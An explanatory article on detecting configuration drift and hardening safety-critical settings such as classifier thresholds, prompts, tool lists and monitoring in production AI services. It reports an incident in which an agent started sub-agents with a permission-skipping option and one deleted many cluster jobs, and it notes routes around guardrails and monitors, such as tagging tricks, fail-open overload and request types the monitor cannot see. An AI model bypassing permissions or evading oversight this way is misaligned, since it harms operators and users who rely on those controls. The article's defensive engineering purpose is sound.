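# Configuration drift detection and rollback for safety-critical settings in production AI systems

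## How a production AI service is configured

A production AI service consists of a trained model and the software that sends it requests and returns its answers. Training determines the model's weights, the numbers inside it. The service also has settings that an operator can edit in minutes, such as the instructions placed before each conversation, the score at which a filter stops a message, or the list of tools the model may use. A setting is safety-critical if changing it can remove or weaken a protection while the weights stay the same. The baseline is the approved, versioned record of what each safety-critical setting must be and where it applies. Configuration drift is a difference between the baseline and the settings the live service uses. Rollback returns the service to an earlier approved and tested state.

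Settings alone can change a service noticeably. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI developer Anthropic, complained for weeks of worse answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three product changes, none of which involved retraining the model. One was a software bug. Another was a lower default for how long the model reasons before answering, which Anthropic changed from high to medium on 4 March and restored 34 days later. The third was an instruction, added on 16 April, to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the instruction, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. Although these changes reduced quality rather than safety, an instruction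 to shorten answers could also lead the model to omit a warning.

### The example service

The example throughout is an invented medical-information assistant, run by a health company, that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, or about 12 a second. Of these, 1,000 are harmful, such as requests for a lethal dose, which is about 42 an hour. A blocking classifier, a separate model that scores messages for harm from 0 to 1, stops anything that scores 0.70 or more. The company has pinned the model version, so every request goes to one dated release. The assistant also has a system prompt, a list of permitted tools and full logging.

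### The path of one request

A user opens the company's phone app and asks whether two painkillers are safe together. The app is one surface, meaning a route by which requests reach the model. The company's website, its programming interface (API) for partner clinics, and its internal staff tool are also surfaces. A gateway at the entry point checks the user's account and rate of use. The operator can change which accounts get in, how much each may send, and which safety checks the gateway runs.

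Routing rules then determine where each request goes. They may send 5% of traffic to a newer model, or send trusted customers to a deployment with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that screen inputs and outputs in real time for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also describes an exemption for some users whom staff have vetted manually. Such an exemption depends on a record of who is exempt, and wrongly listing a customer as exempt removes the blocking for that customer even if the classifier and its threshold are correctly configured.

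Next the service places the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, ahead of the user's message. The medical assistant's prompt might instruct the model to quote only published dosage limits and to refer anyone in danger to the emergency services. The prompt is ordinary text, so one edit can delete the sentence about emergencies.

The input classifier scores the question. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models through a service called Bedrock, where customers group their filters into a "guardrail". According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the filters evaluate the input in parallel, and if one intervenes, Bedrock discards the model's work and returns a message configured by the customer. The customer chooses the filters and their settings. AWS supplies the models behind the filters and updates them from time to time without any action by the customer.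 Suppose the medical assistant's classifier came from a supplier with the same policy, and an update lowered a question's score from 0.74 to 0.66. The question would now pass, even though the threshold would still be 0.70.

The painkiller question scores low and goes on to the model. The call specifies a model version and sampling parameters. Temperature controls randomness, a token limit caps the length, and on many recent models an effort level controls how much the model reasons before answering. Claude Code sent its default effort level as a parameter on each call. Anthropic reported that the three changes did not affect its API, so the same weights performed differently in different products. If an operator requests "latest" instead of a dated release, the supplier can replace the model without the operator editing anything.

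While preparing its answer, the model may request a tool, which is a function in other software. The medical assistant's list permits two tools, one that looks up drug interactions in a database and one that searches clinic opening hours, and the service refuses all other calls. Adding one line to the list could let the model write to patient records. Filters can also act at this stage. For agents, which are systems that use a model and tools to carry out tasks, Microsoft offers four checkpoints: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the content the tool returns, and the final output. The two tool checkpoints are still in preview and do nothing unless the customer's guardrail contains controls for them.

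The output classifier then scores the drafted answer. In the example, it is the same classifier with the same threshold of 0.70. Bedrock can replace a failing answer with the blocked message or mask sensitive details in it. An answer that passes reaches the user unchanged.

The last setting is logging, which is off on Bedrock until the customer turns it on, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. It covers only calls through one endpoint (network address). Each log entry holds the time, the caller's identity, the model identifier, the request and the answer. Turning logging off doesn't change the answers, so users wouldn't notice, but it removes the material for later review, including the offline monitoring that Anthropic uses to find successful evasions of its filters. Offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because nobody is waiting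 for their result.

### Flags, defaults, inheritance and thresholds

Operators keep many of these values in configuration files, which are lists of names and values that engineers can store under version control like program code. Some services also separate drafts from releases. On AWS Bedrock, each guardrail has a working draft that the customer can edit freely and use to create fixed versions. Each request specifies a guardrail and a version, so an application that specifies the draft will pick up every experimental edit.

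A feature flag is an on/off value that the software looks up while it runs, so an operator can switch a behaviour without releasing new code. Flags often apply to only some users or some versions of an app. One flag that clearly affects safety is "Fail Open" in MuleSoft's gateway software, which can send prompts to Bedrock's filters for checking. The flag takes effect only when the check itself fails or times out. It is off by default, so the gateway rejects the request. If an operator turns it on, the gateway lets the request through unmoderated.

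A default is the value that applies when nobody has chosen one. Microsoft filters four categories of harmful content at medium severity unless the customer configures something else, and AWS leaves logging off. Defaults are easy to overlook because they may not appear in the customer's configuration file. When a supplier changes a default, it changes how the system behaves for every customer who relied on it, even though their configuration files stay the same.

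Inheritance rules determine which value applies when several levels of a system configure the same setting, and suppliers have adopted opposite rules. Under Microsoft's, an agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's, but a custom guardrail on the agent fully overrides the model's. In Microsoft's example, the model has violence detection set to High, while the agent has it set to Low for inputs and outputs, with no control for tools. The agent then runs at Low, and nothing scans its tool calls or the content they return.

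Bedrock applies guardrails from the organisation, the account and the individual request together, and the most restrictive control takes precedence where they overlap, according to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a preview draft. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) announces that the organisation-wide layer has left preview. If the health company sets 0.70 for the whole organisation and one team sets 0.90 on its own agent, the agent blocks at 0.90 under an override rule and at 0.70 under a strictest-wins rule. Moving the service from one supplier to the other can therefore remove a protection even if the engineer copies every value correctly.

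Even when the strictest guardrail setting applies, protection depends on smaller settings. Applications on Bedrock can tag parts of an input so that the guardrail checks only those parts. AWS advises administrators to set the organisation's policy to "ignore" these tags, since a member account could otherwise use them to get around the guardrail. The sample policy beside that advice, however, sets this to "honor".

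A threshold is the point on a scale at which a control acts. Lowering it stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The medical assistant gets 999,000 harmless requests a day, so wrongly stopping an extra 0.1% of them means turning away 999 more, about as many as all the harmful requests it gets in a day. Complaints from the people turned away put pressure on the operator to raise the threshold.

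The direction of the scale can also cause confusion. Microsoft's strictest filter blocks content of low, medium and high severity. Its overview of guardrails accordingly describes Low as flagging everything of low severity and above, yet labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". *What is the right setting to allow severe content?* (Kumar, 2025) describes four hours with Microsoft's support staff over blocked content, and a documentation page and a settings screen that gave opposite meanings to "high". A setting written as a comparison, such as "block when the score is 0.70 or more", is less ambiguous than a word.

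### Declared, running and effective values

A setting's declared value is the one in the stored configuration. Its running value is the one a live process has loaded. Its effective value is the one that applies to a particular request after all flags, overrides and exemptions are taken into account.

In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, a program can keep using an old setting after the stored configuration changes. In the Kubernetes tutorial *Updating Configuration via a ConfigMap*, three copies of a small program print the name of a fruit, which each copy received from the stored configuration when it started. After the reader changes the stored value from apples to mangoes, the copies keep printing apples until the reader restarts them. If heavier traffic causes Kubernetes to start extra copies before then, the new ones print mangoes while the old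 ones still print apples. A safety threshold delivered this way could be 0.70 for one user and 0.80 for the next, depending on which server took the request. Kubernetes can also deliver settings as a file that it refreshes in place, but a program that reads the file only at startup will miss the change.

*Network Management Datastore Architecture (NMDA)* (Bjorklund, Schoenwaelder and colleagues, 2018), a standard for network devices, addresses the same problem. It separates a device's stored configuration from its "operational state", which includes the values the device is using. In the standard, "running" refers to the stored configuration, so it corresponds to a declared value. The stored configuration and the values in use can differ because a change takes time to spread, because the configuration refers to hardware that is absent, or because an old setting stays in force until open connections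 close. The standard also lets each value in use carry a label recording its origin, such as "intended" for stored configuration, "learned" for a value picked up from another system, "default", or "unknown".

All three values can differ at once. Suppose the medical assistant's threshold was 0.80 during a trial, and an engineer corrects the stored file to the approved 0.70. The servers read the file only when they start, and nobody restarts them, so they still hold 0.80. Meanwhile, a feature flag left on from an old experiment replaces the threshold with 0.90 for every request from one release of the phone app.

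| Score of the message | Declared value 0.70 | Running value 0.80 | Effective value 0.90 (that app release) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | block | pass | pass |
| 0.85 | block | block | pass |
| 0.95 | block | block | block |

The engineer who opens the file sees the approved number, and a colleague who queries a server gets 0.80, the effective value on the website. In the affected app release the effective value is 0.90, so users get answers to messages that score 0.85, which the values in the file and on the servers would have blocked. An origin label on the 0.90 would have shown that it came from the flag.

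### Origins of the practice

Configuration management began in weapons and space engineering. GlobalSpec's *Engineering and Technology Management Tools and Applications* traces it to the 1950s, when people working on missile launches found that they had poor records of changes to prototypes already in orbit. By the same account, the US Air Force issued a manual in 1962 and revised it in 1964, the year NASA released one for the Apollo programme. Bashaw and Gardella (1967), in *AFSCM 375-1 in Retrospect*, defined the discipline as managing the technical requirements that define a system and any changes to them. The Air Force manual they reviewed set three baselines as reference points, for the programme's requirements, the design and the finished product. They also described a project whose controlled items were too small. It wrote separate specifications for 115 pieces of equipment, and the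 reviews overwhelmed its staff until they grouped some of the pieces into a single package.

Computer administrators took up the idea as their networks grew. Mark Burgess introduced Cfengine at Oslo University in 1993. An administrator describes the state that each machine should be in, and the software works out the changes. In *Cfengine some facts*, Burgess calls the central property convergence, meaning that every run either moves the machine towards the described state or leaves it alone. Later products also recorded departures from the intended state. Red Hat's *Managing Configuration Drift* describes a tool that could compare a server's files with their previous version or with a "pinned" snapshot of an approved state. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote guidance on baselines for government systems.

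These tools dealt mainly with files, software packages and permissions on servers. An AI service has those too, but much of the configuration that governs its answers may be in a prompt editor or a supplier's web console. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends a separate versioned store for system prompts, guardrail settings, tool permissions and decision boundaries, because infrastructure management tools do not consistently cover them. One common mistake AWS lists is treating prompts and guardrail settings as low-risk and changing them without approval.

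## Which settings are safety-critical

An operator can sort settings reliably by checking whether any permitted value of each one could remove or weaken a protection before another control caught the change. If so, the setting is safety-critical and needs an entry in the baseline. This test can identify settings that seem unrelated to safety, such as a prompt whose edits look like copy-editing or a server region that looks like a choice about cost.

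"Permitted" covers every value the software will accept, including values nobody has tried. The medical assistant's threshold is a sensible 0.70, but if the software accepts any number up to 1, someone could enter 0.99 and let nearly every harmful request through. The app's colour scheme also has hundreds of permitted values, but none of them affects a protection. An operator could narrow the threshold's permitted range by making the gateway reject any value above 0.70. Engineers could then only make the filter stricter by editing the threshold, and the setting to watch would be the gateway's limit.

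The other control has to act before the harm occurs, it can't share the same weakness, and the operator has to protect its settings as well. Because the medical assistant's input and output checks share a classifier and a threshold, a single bad edit weakens both. With two separate filters, an operator might leave each off the list because the other exists, and end up checking neither. The model's training to refuse harmful requests is also a control, but operators add classifiers because users find ways around that training. The classifier's threshold therefore still belongs on the list.

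### Applying the test

Any flag that switches a protection off is safety-critical, and so is the less obvious setting that leaves a filter on but stops it from blocking. For each filter on Bedrock, the customer chooses between "Block" and "Detect (no action)", according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. Under "Detect", the filter scores every message but stops none of them. Microsoft's similar "Annotate only" mode returns labels with the answer instead of blocking it. A baseline entry of "violence filter: on" would match a filter in either mode, so the entry must also include the action.

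Exemption rules are safety-critical because they can cancel a correct setting for part of the traffic. Administrators who enforce a Bedrock guardrail across a company can exclude particular models from it, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* explains. They can also choose "Selective" checking, which covers only content that callers tag. Microsoft lets administrators exempt individual deployments from a company's minimum guardrails, and suggests doing so for test environments and for older deployments that can't meet new requirements. But an older deployment may still have customers, who would lose the protection.

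The entire system prompt and the entire list of permitted tools are safety-critical, since one edit can delete any line of the prompt or add any tool. If the medical assistant gained a tool that could write to patient records, one mistaken call could change a prescription, and a classifier trained to spot harmful text might not flag an instruction to set a dose to 50 milligrams.

Staff depend on logging and alert recipients to learn that another protection has failed, though these settings stop nothing themselves. OpenAI can send safety alerts to a webhook, an address on the customer's own server. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, customers configure webhooks separately for each API project and for ChatGPT workspaces. A company that has six projects but configures webhooks for only five will receive no webhook alerts about the sixth. OpenAI's *Misalignment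 monitoring* explains that each message contains only an alert's ID, so the customer's software must fetch the details with a key that has permission to read alerts. If an engineer replaces that key with one that lacks the permission, messages will keep arriving but the software won't be able to retrieve the details. The recipient's address and the key's permissions therefore belong on the list.

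Changing the routing or the model version can change which filter applies, even if no one edits a filter. AWS says that an administrator who enforces a guardrail on a Bedrock account has to do so in every region. A rule that sends overflow traffic to a new region could therefore bypass the guardrail. Microsoft's default threshold is medium severity for text models and low for image models, and filtering isn't available for some model types. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* states that Google doesn't change the adjustable filters of a released model but may change them for later versions, so an operator who upgrades the model and keeps the same threshold may get different blocking.

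A setting that controls what happens when a check fails is safety-critical if it can let the system continue without the check, as MuleSoft's "Fail Open" flag does. The safer design is to fail closed, which means refusing or restricting service when a protection is missing or unavailable. For example, Microsoft returns an error if a request names a filter configuration that doesn't exist. AWS warns that an incorrect guardrail identifier in a company-wide Bedrock policy leaves the safeguards unenforced and also makes the models unusable. A typing error there could therefore cause an outage, though staff would at least notice it.

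### Filters at three providers

The large providers differ widely in what they filter by default and in who may change it.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure | Google Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable filtering if the customer configures nothing | None, unless an administrator enforces a guardrail | Text models: medium severity and above | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later |
| What the scale measures | Confidence that content is harmful | Severity of the harm | Probability of harm, and in some cases severity |
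| Who can change it | Staff with the right account permissions; for a company-wide guardrail, administrators of the management account | Holders of an account owner role; callers can also select another guardrail per request | The developer, in each request |
| Limits on loosening | Company-wide guardrails, if enforced | Microsoft's approval to turn off the main harm filters | Google always blocks some core harms |

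A Bedrock guardrail evaluates only the calls that use it, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. If a developer leaves the guardrail's identifier and version out of a call and no administrator has enforced a guardrail, nothing filters the request. An administrator can close this gap by writing an access policy that requires a particular guardrail, an option introduced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025). Bedrock then rejects calls that don't match. The access policy is then safety-critical too, because deleting the requirement would reopen the gap.

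Bedrock's filters have four strengths. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines "High" as the strictest, blocking anything the filter classifies as harmful with low, medium or high confidence. "Low" blocks only high-confidence cases, and "None" blocks nothing. According to *Policy*, a page from Turbot, which sells tools for managing cloud settings, the console's suggested settings are medium strength for five categories of harmful content and high strength for prompt attacks. On Azure, a threshold of "High" lets through everything except the most severe content, so copying "High" from Bedrock to Azure would replace the strictest setting with a lax one.

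Any Azure customer can adjust the thresholds for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, separately for prompts and answers. Turning those filters off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" may apply for full control, and Microsoft is not currently admitting new ones. For most customers, then, the loosest permitted setting blocks only high-severity content. The filter for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, is on by default, but any customer may turn it off. The filter for indirect attacks, which are instructions hidden in documents the model reads, is off by default. If the medical assistant began reading documents that patients upload, its operator would have to turn that filter on.

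According to Microsoft, someone at the customer's company needs an account owner role to create a guardrail, and assigning one to a model takes effect immediately. A caller can also specify a different guardrail in a request's header, which overrides the deployment's guardrail for that request. If a tester creates a permissive guardrail and forgets about it, applications that call the model can still use it. The list of guardrails in an account is therefore safety-critical, even if every deployment has the right one.

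An Azure deployment's own guardrail is still safety-critical when the company sets minimum guardrails for its deployments. Only staff with an owner or policy contributor role can create or edit these minimums, so the team that runs a model may not be able to loosen them. Microsoft reports which deployments violate the minimums, but only after a scan, whose duration depends on how many resources it covers. Since a change to a deployment's guardrail takes effect at once, users could be exposed before the scan finds the change.

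Google gives developers the most freedom. Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable categories for the Gemini API: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. The filters for all five are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and Google justifies this by citing the models' "inherent safety". Developers set the thresholds in the code of each request. Google also blocks certain core harms, such as content that endangers children. Customers can't adjust this protection, so it doesn't need an entry in their baseline.

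The thresholds on this API depend on the probability that content is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may find the second more severe. For the medical assistant, an oddly worded question about a lethal dose could get a low probability and still be among the most dangerous messages of the day. The default method in Google Cloud's API also uses severity, while the settings in Google Cloud's console use only probability. The method is therefore a separate setting from the threshold.

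Google Cloud's documentation also shows why an operator should set every value explicitly. The list of thresholds gives "off" as the default for recent models, but the sample for direct web requests still marks blocking at medium and above as the default. An engineer who read only the sample could leave the field blank and wrongly believe that a filter was running. Google Cloud also restricts access to BLOCK_NONE, which stops blocking but still returns the scores, but not to "off", which stops blocking and returns no scores.

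### What loosening a threshold costs

Operators have good reason to loosen a filter, because a looser filter wrongly blocks fewer harmless requests. This example assumes that the medical assistant's classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless ones at a threshold of 0.70. At 0.85, it catches 80% and wrongly blocks 0.05%. The table applies these rates to the assistant's 1,000 harmful and 999,000 harmless requests a day.

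| Per day | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 950 | 800 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 200 |
| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | about 2,000 | about 500 |
| All errors | about 2,050 | about 700 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 32% | 62% |

Raising the threshold quadruples the misses, but it also cuts total errors by about two-thirds and nearly doubles the share of blocks that are correct, so the filter appears to improve by two common measures. For each additional miss, about ten harmless users avoid a wrongful block (1,500 divided by 150). The change makes sense only if one missed harmful request does less damage than ten wrongful blocks, which few operators would accept for requests about lethal doses.

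Staff are also more likely to hear about wrongful blocks than about misses. Someone whose question about painkillers gets blocked may complain the same day, while someone who learns what dose is lethal has no reason to report it. A manager who relies on complaints would see wrongful blocks fall by three-quarters and might never learn of the extra 150 misses.

Real systems face the same pressure. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. An earlier version refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practical use. The new system flagged 0.05% in a trial on live traffic. At the medical assistant's volume, those rates would mean 3,800 and 500 refusals a day. The reduction came from redesigning the classifiers, and the new system also resisted attacks better. An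 operator with too many wrongful blocks can therefore look for a better classifier before raising the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for several of their classifiers to meet a target, such as flagging 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. A threshold chosen this way suits only the classifier it was set for, so the baseline should pair each threshold with a classifier version.

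### A protection that depends on the type of request

Some safety-critical choices don't look like settings at all. OpenAI runs a monitoring system for its Astra models that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions correctly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system reviews the model's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. How much protection a customer gets depends on how the developer sends requests, as OpenAI sets out:

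| Type of request | Monitored | Can OpenAI stop the conversation automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with none of these | Yes, with alerts if the customer has configured them | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

Persisted reasoning keeps the model's earlier reasoning available in later calls, a WebSocket is a connection that stays open, and compaction shortens a long conversation's history. Any of the three lets the system link a new request to an earlier conversation and so determine what to block. A developer normally chooses among them for speed, cost or compatibility with older code. Switching to Chat Completions removes this safety check, though other OpenAI safety checks still apply.

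The type of request is safety-critical under the test for any agent that can do damage. Although this choice may be part of the program's code, the operator can avoid counting every line of code as a setting by listing only the required outcome, for example that all agent traffic uses the Responses API with persisted reasoning. A gateway can then refuse anything else. The choice matters little for the medical assistant with its two lookup tools, because the assistant can't change any data. If the company added the tool that writes to patient records, the choice would become critical even though nobody had changed it. The operator should therefore apply the test again to related settings when the tool list changes.

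An application's retry rule matters for the same reason. When the monitor blocks a request, OpenAI returns an error and tells developers not to retry the work automatically. Many programs respond to errors by trying another route, and one that fell back to Chat Completions would resume the blocked work where this monitor doesn't operate.

The monitor also doesn't justify leaving tool permissions off the list, because it runs asynchronously alongside the agent. An action may be complete before the monitor detects a problem, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI advises customers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. A person who must approve each change to a patient record acts before the harm, so an operator could reasonably count that approval as the other control, provided the approval requirement is on the list.

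Zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep the customer's data, should also be treated as a safety-critical setting. It protects privacy, but it prevents OpenAI from explaining in detail why a conversation was stopped, which leaves investigators with less information. It may still be best to leave the setting on and have the customer keep fuller records internally.

### Settings that affect quality

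The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 are harder to classify, since the complaints were about how well the product worked. Anthropic had lowered the default effort level because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users could choose a higher level, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. A default can therefore determine what most users get even when they are free to change it.

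The bug arose from a change on 26 March to how the product stored conversations. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

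The test gives different results for these three changes. The system prompt belongs on the list because its lines can contain protections and their effects are hard to predict. Anthropic found the harm from the instruction to keep answers short only when it removed prompt lines to measure the effect of each. The harm appeared in both models it tested. Anthropic has since committed to running a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

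The effort level is a borderline case. Anthropic's account concerns coding quality and reports no loss of safety, so it is weak evidence that effort settings are safety-critical in general. But in the medical assistant, less reasoning could mean missing a dangerous drug interaction. The company can check by running its safety tests at every effort level the software accepts. If the assistant passes at all of them, effort can stay off the list. If it passes only at medium and above, the company can block the lower levels and add that limit to the list.

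The caching fault was a code error that applied an intended change too often, so comparing settings with a baseline would probably have found nothing wrong. A setting that controls how much of its earlier reasoning an agent keeps should still be on the list if the agent's tools can do damage. An odd choice of tool may waste an hour in a coding session, but it could be dangerous when the agent is working in a patient's record.

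### The cost of a long list

Almost any setting might affect safety somehow. The main drawback of listing them all as safety-critical is the demand on reviewers' attention. If staff change each listed setting twice a month and a careful review takes 30 minutes, a list of 30 settings needs 30 hours of review a month. A list of 300 needs 300 hours, nearly two full-time jobs. If the company provides only 30 hours for the longer list, reviewers have three minutes for each change, whether it is a line missing from a system prompt or a new cache size. Bashaw and Gardella describe reviewers overwhelmed by the same problem.

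Grouping items helped those reviewers, and it helps here too, because the system prompt can be one entry and the tool list another. Enforced limits can shorten the list much further. If the health company ran 20 agents and filtered four categories of harm in both prompts and answers, it would have 160 thresholds. AWS applies the strictest guardrail, so eight company-wide thresholds would set a minimum for every agent, and the list would need only those eight, the exemption and tagging rules, and any agent that requires stricter values. Microsoft lets an agent's own guardrail fully override its model's, so the company would have to list all 160 if it gave every agent a custom guardrail.

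Listing a setting as safety-critical when it isn't wastes reviewers' time, and they will soon complain. Omitting a safety-critical setting creates a coverage gap, a setting or surface missing from the baseline, which no later comparison with the baseline can reveal. A doubtful setting should therefore start on the list and come off only when safety tests across its permitted values show no loss of protection.

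## What a hardened baseline contains

Once an operator knows which settings are safety-critical, it has to write down what each of them must be. The US government's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues, 2011; updated by NIST in 2019) gives a widely used definition of this record, which it calls a baseline configuration. It is a set of specifications for a system, or for one item within it, that an organisation has formally reviewed and agreed at a given time and can change only through its change-control procedures. An unreviewed copy of the servers' current settings doesn't meet this definition. It could help someone draft a baseline, but approving it unread would turn any existing mistake into the official value.

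The guide supports SP 800-53, NIST's much larger catalogue of security and privacy controls. One control, CM-2, requires an organisation to document a current baseline and keep it under configuration control. The organisation must review the baseline at a frequency it chooses, in circumstances it specifies, and whenever it installs or upgrades components. Under an enhancement to CM-2, it should also keep earlier versions to support rollback. Another control, CM-6, requires the settings' values to reflect the "most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements", and requires staff to document and approve any deviation. NIST's examples of settings include file permissions, ports and remote connections, so an AI operator has to apply the same rules to prompts, thresholds and tool lists. Under CM-2, the medical assistant's company would have to review its threshold when it adopted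 a new model release, even if nobody wanted to change the threshold.

### What hardening adds

A hardened baseline gives each setting the strictest value that still lets the service do its job. It also removes options that nobody needs and makes the system fail closed by default.

Finding the strictest workable threshold takes judgement, since a threshold of 0 would block every request. Suppose that at 0.60 the medical assistant's classifier would catch 97% of harmful requests and wrongly block 0.5% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.60 would then catch 20 more harmful requests a day and turn away about 3,000 more harmless users, or 150 for each extra catch. The move from 0.85 to 0.70 turns away only ten for each extra catch. The company could reasonably stop at 0.70, but a service with more dangerous subject matter might set the threshold lower.

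Unused options are a risk because old software or instructions may still invoke them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discloses one such incident, and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary, recounts it. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with an option that skips permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the cluster had rejected the option, the outdated instructions would have caused an error message. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. In *Improving our alignment and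 security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also reports retiring old infrastructure configurations and setting its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

If the medical assistant's classifier goes down for ten minutes, failing closed by refusing all requests turns away about 7,000 people. Failing open lets about seven harmful requests reach the model, which would refuse some of them anyway. Although many operators would fail open on those averages alone, doing so allows anyone who discovers that the filter disappears under heavy load to overload it deliberately and then send as many harmful requests as they like. The company can also restrict the service instead of closing it. During the outage, the app could show fixed entries from the drug-interaction database and the emergency services number, without any text from the model.

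### One entry, field by field

An entry has to tell an engineer what to check and tell a reviewer why the value matters. The medical assistant's entry for its threshold could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Setting | Harm score at which the classifier stops a message, for inputs and outputs; action: block |
| Surfaces | Phone app, website, clinic API, staff tool |
| Approved value and permitted range | 0.70; on-call staff may use any value from 0.60 to 0.70 |
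| Owner | Head of clinical safety |
| Reason | Requests for lethal doses; at 0.85 the classifier misses four times as many |
| Supporting test result | Caught 1,900 of 2,000 harmful test messages; wrongly blocked 20 of 10,000 harmless ones |
| Dependencies | Classifier version 3.2, one dated model release, system prompt version 41 |
| Exceptions | Toxicology services at partner clinics: 0.85 until 31 January 2027, with full logging |
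| If the check is unavailable | Stop answers from the model; show fixed safety information |

The permitted range extends in only one direction from the approved value. During a surge of harmful requests, an on-call engineer can lower the threshold to 0.65 immediately but needs approval to raise it to 0.75. The lower limit of 0.60 prevents the engineer from making the setting so strict that the assistant becomes useless.

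The owner is listed as a job title so that the entry still has an owner after an employee leaves. The reason field records what the current value protects against, so that anyone who proposes a change years later can look it up.

A baseline should record the sample size for each test result. With 2,000 harmful messages, a measured catch rate of 95% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. With 100 messages, the margin would be about four points, so the true rate could plausibly be 91%, in which case the classifier would miss 90 harmful requests a day instead of 50. The wrongful-block rate is based on only 20 errors, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.12% to 0.31%, or 1,200 to 3,100 wrongful blocks a day. All these margins assume that the test messages resemble real traffic.

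Dependencies show when a test result expires: if the supplier replaces classifier 3.2, the company has to repeat the test.

Exceptions are easy to forget, so each one needs an end date. Suppose the toxicology services send 20,000 requests a day, of which 20 are harmful, the same share as elsewhere. The classifier would miss four of the harmful requests a day at a threshold of 0.85 and one at 0.70. The exception would therefore allow 90 extra misses over 30 days, or about 1,100 if it were forgotten for a year. The software should restore 0.70 automatically on the end date unless the owner has renewed the exception.

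### Approving the settings as one tested set

Each entry may look acceptable on its own even when the combination is unsafe. In the medical assistant, a harmful request succeeds only if the classifier misses it and the model then answers it. At a threshold of 0.70, the classifier misses 50 harmful requests a day. Suppose the model refuses 90% of those and answers the other five. One team proposes a friendlier system prompt that lowers the model's refusal rate to 70%. Another proposes raising the classifier's threshold to 0.85.

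| Configuration | Missed by the classifier | Refused by the model | Harmful answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| New prompt only | 50 | 70% | 15 |
| New threshold only | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Both | 200 | 70% | 60 |

If the company tolerated up to 15 extra harmful answers a day from a change, separate reviewers would approve both proposals, even though together they add 55. This calculation assumes that the model refuses the same share of requests regardless of which ones the classifier misses. Requests with unusual wording might get past both the classifier and the model, which would raise the total, and only a test of the whole configuration would reveal it.

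The number of possible combinations also grows quickly. With three prompts, two model releases, two classifier versions and three thresholds in circulation, the service could run in 36 configurations. An operator that approves complete sets needs to test only the few it intends to use. Each set gets its own version number, and a change to any part, even one line of the prompt, creates a new version. Staff can then use one number to identify what was running at a given time, as long as the servers loaded that version.

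A digital signature protects a version after approval. Software computes a fingerprint of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with the approver's private key. Every server holds the matching public key and checks the signature before loading the file. If someone changes a value from 0.70 to 0.90 after approval, the check fails and the server keeps the version it already has.

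The signature shows that the key holder approved this exact file, but not that 0.70 was a sensible choice or that no feature flag overrides it. Old versions also keep their valid signatures, so a faulty script could reload last year's looser settings without causing an error. Servers should reject any version older than the current one unless staff have approved a rollback. Signing can work at a much larger scale than a settings file requires. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap reports that the company now signs all its internal token traffic, the text fragments its models process, and that this has caught one very rare and harmless fault.

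### Eleven months without biological classifiers

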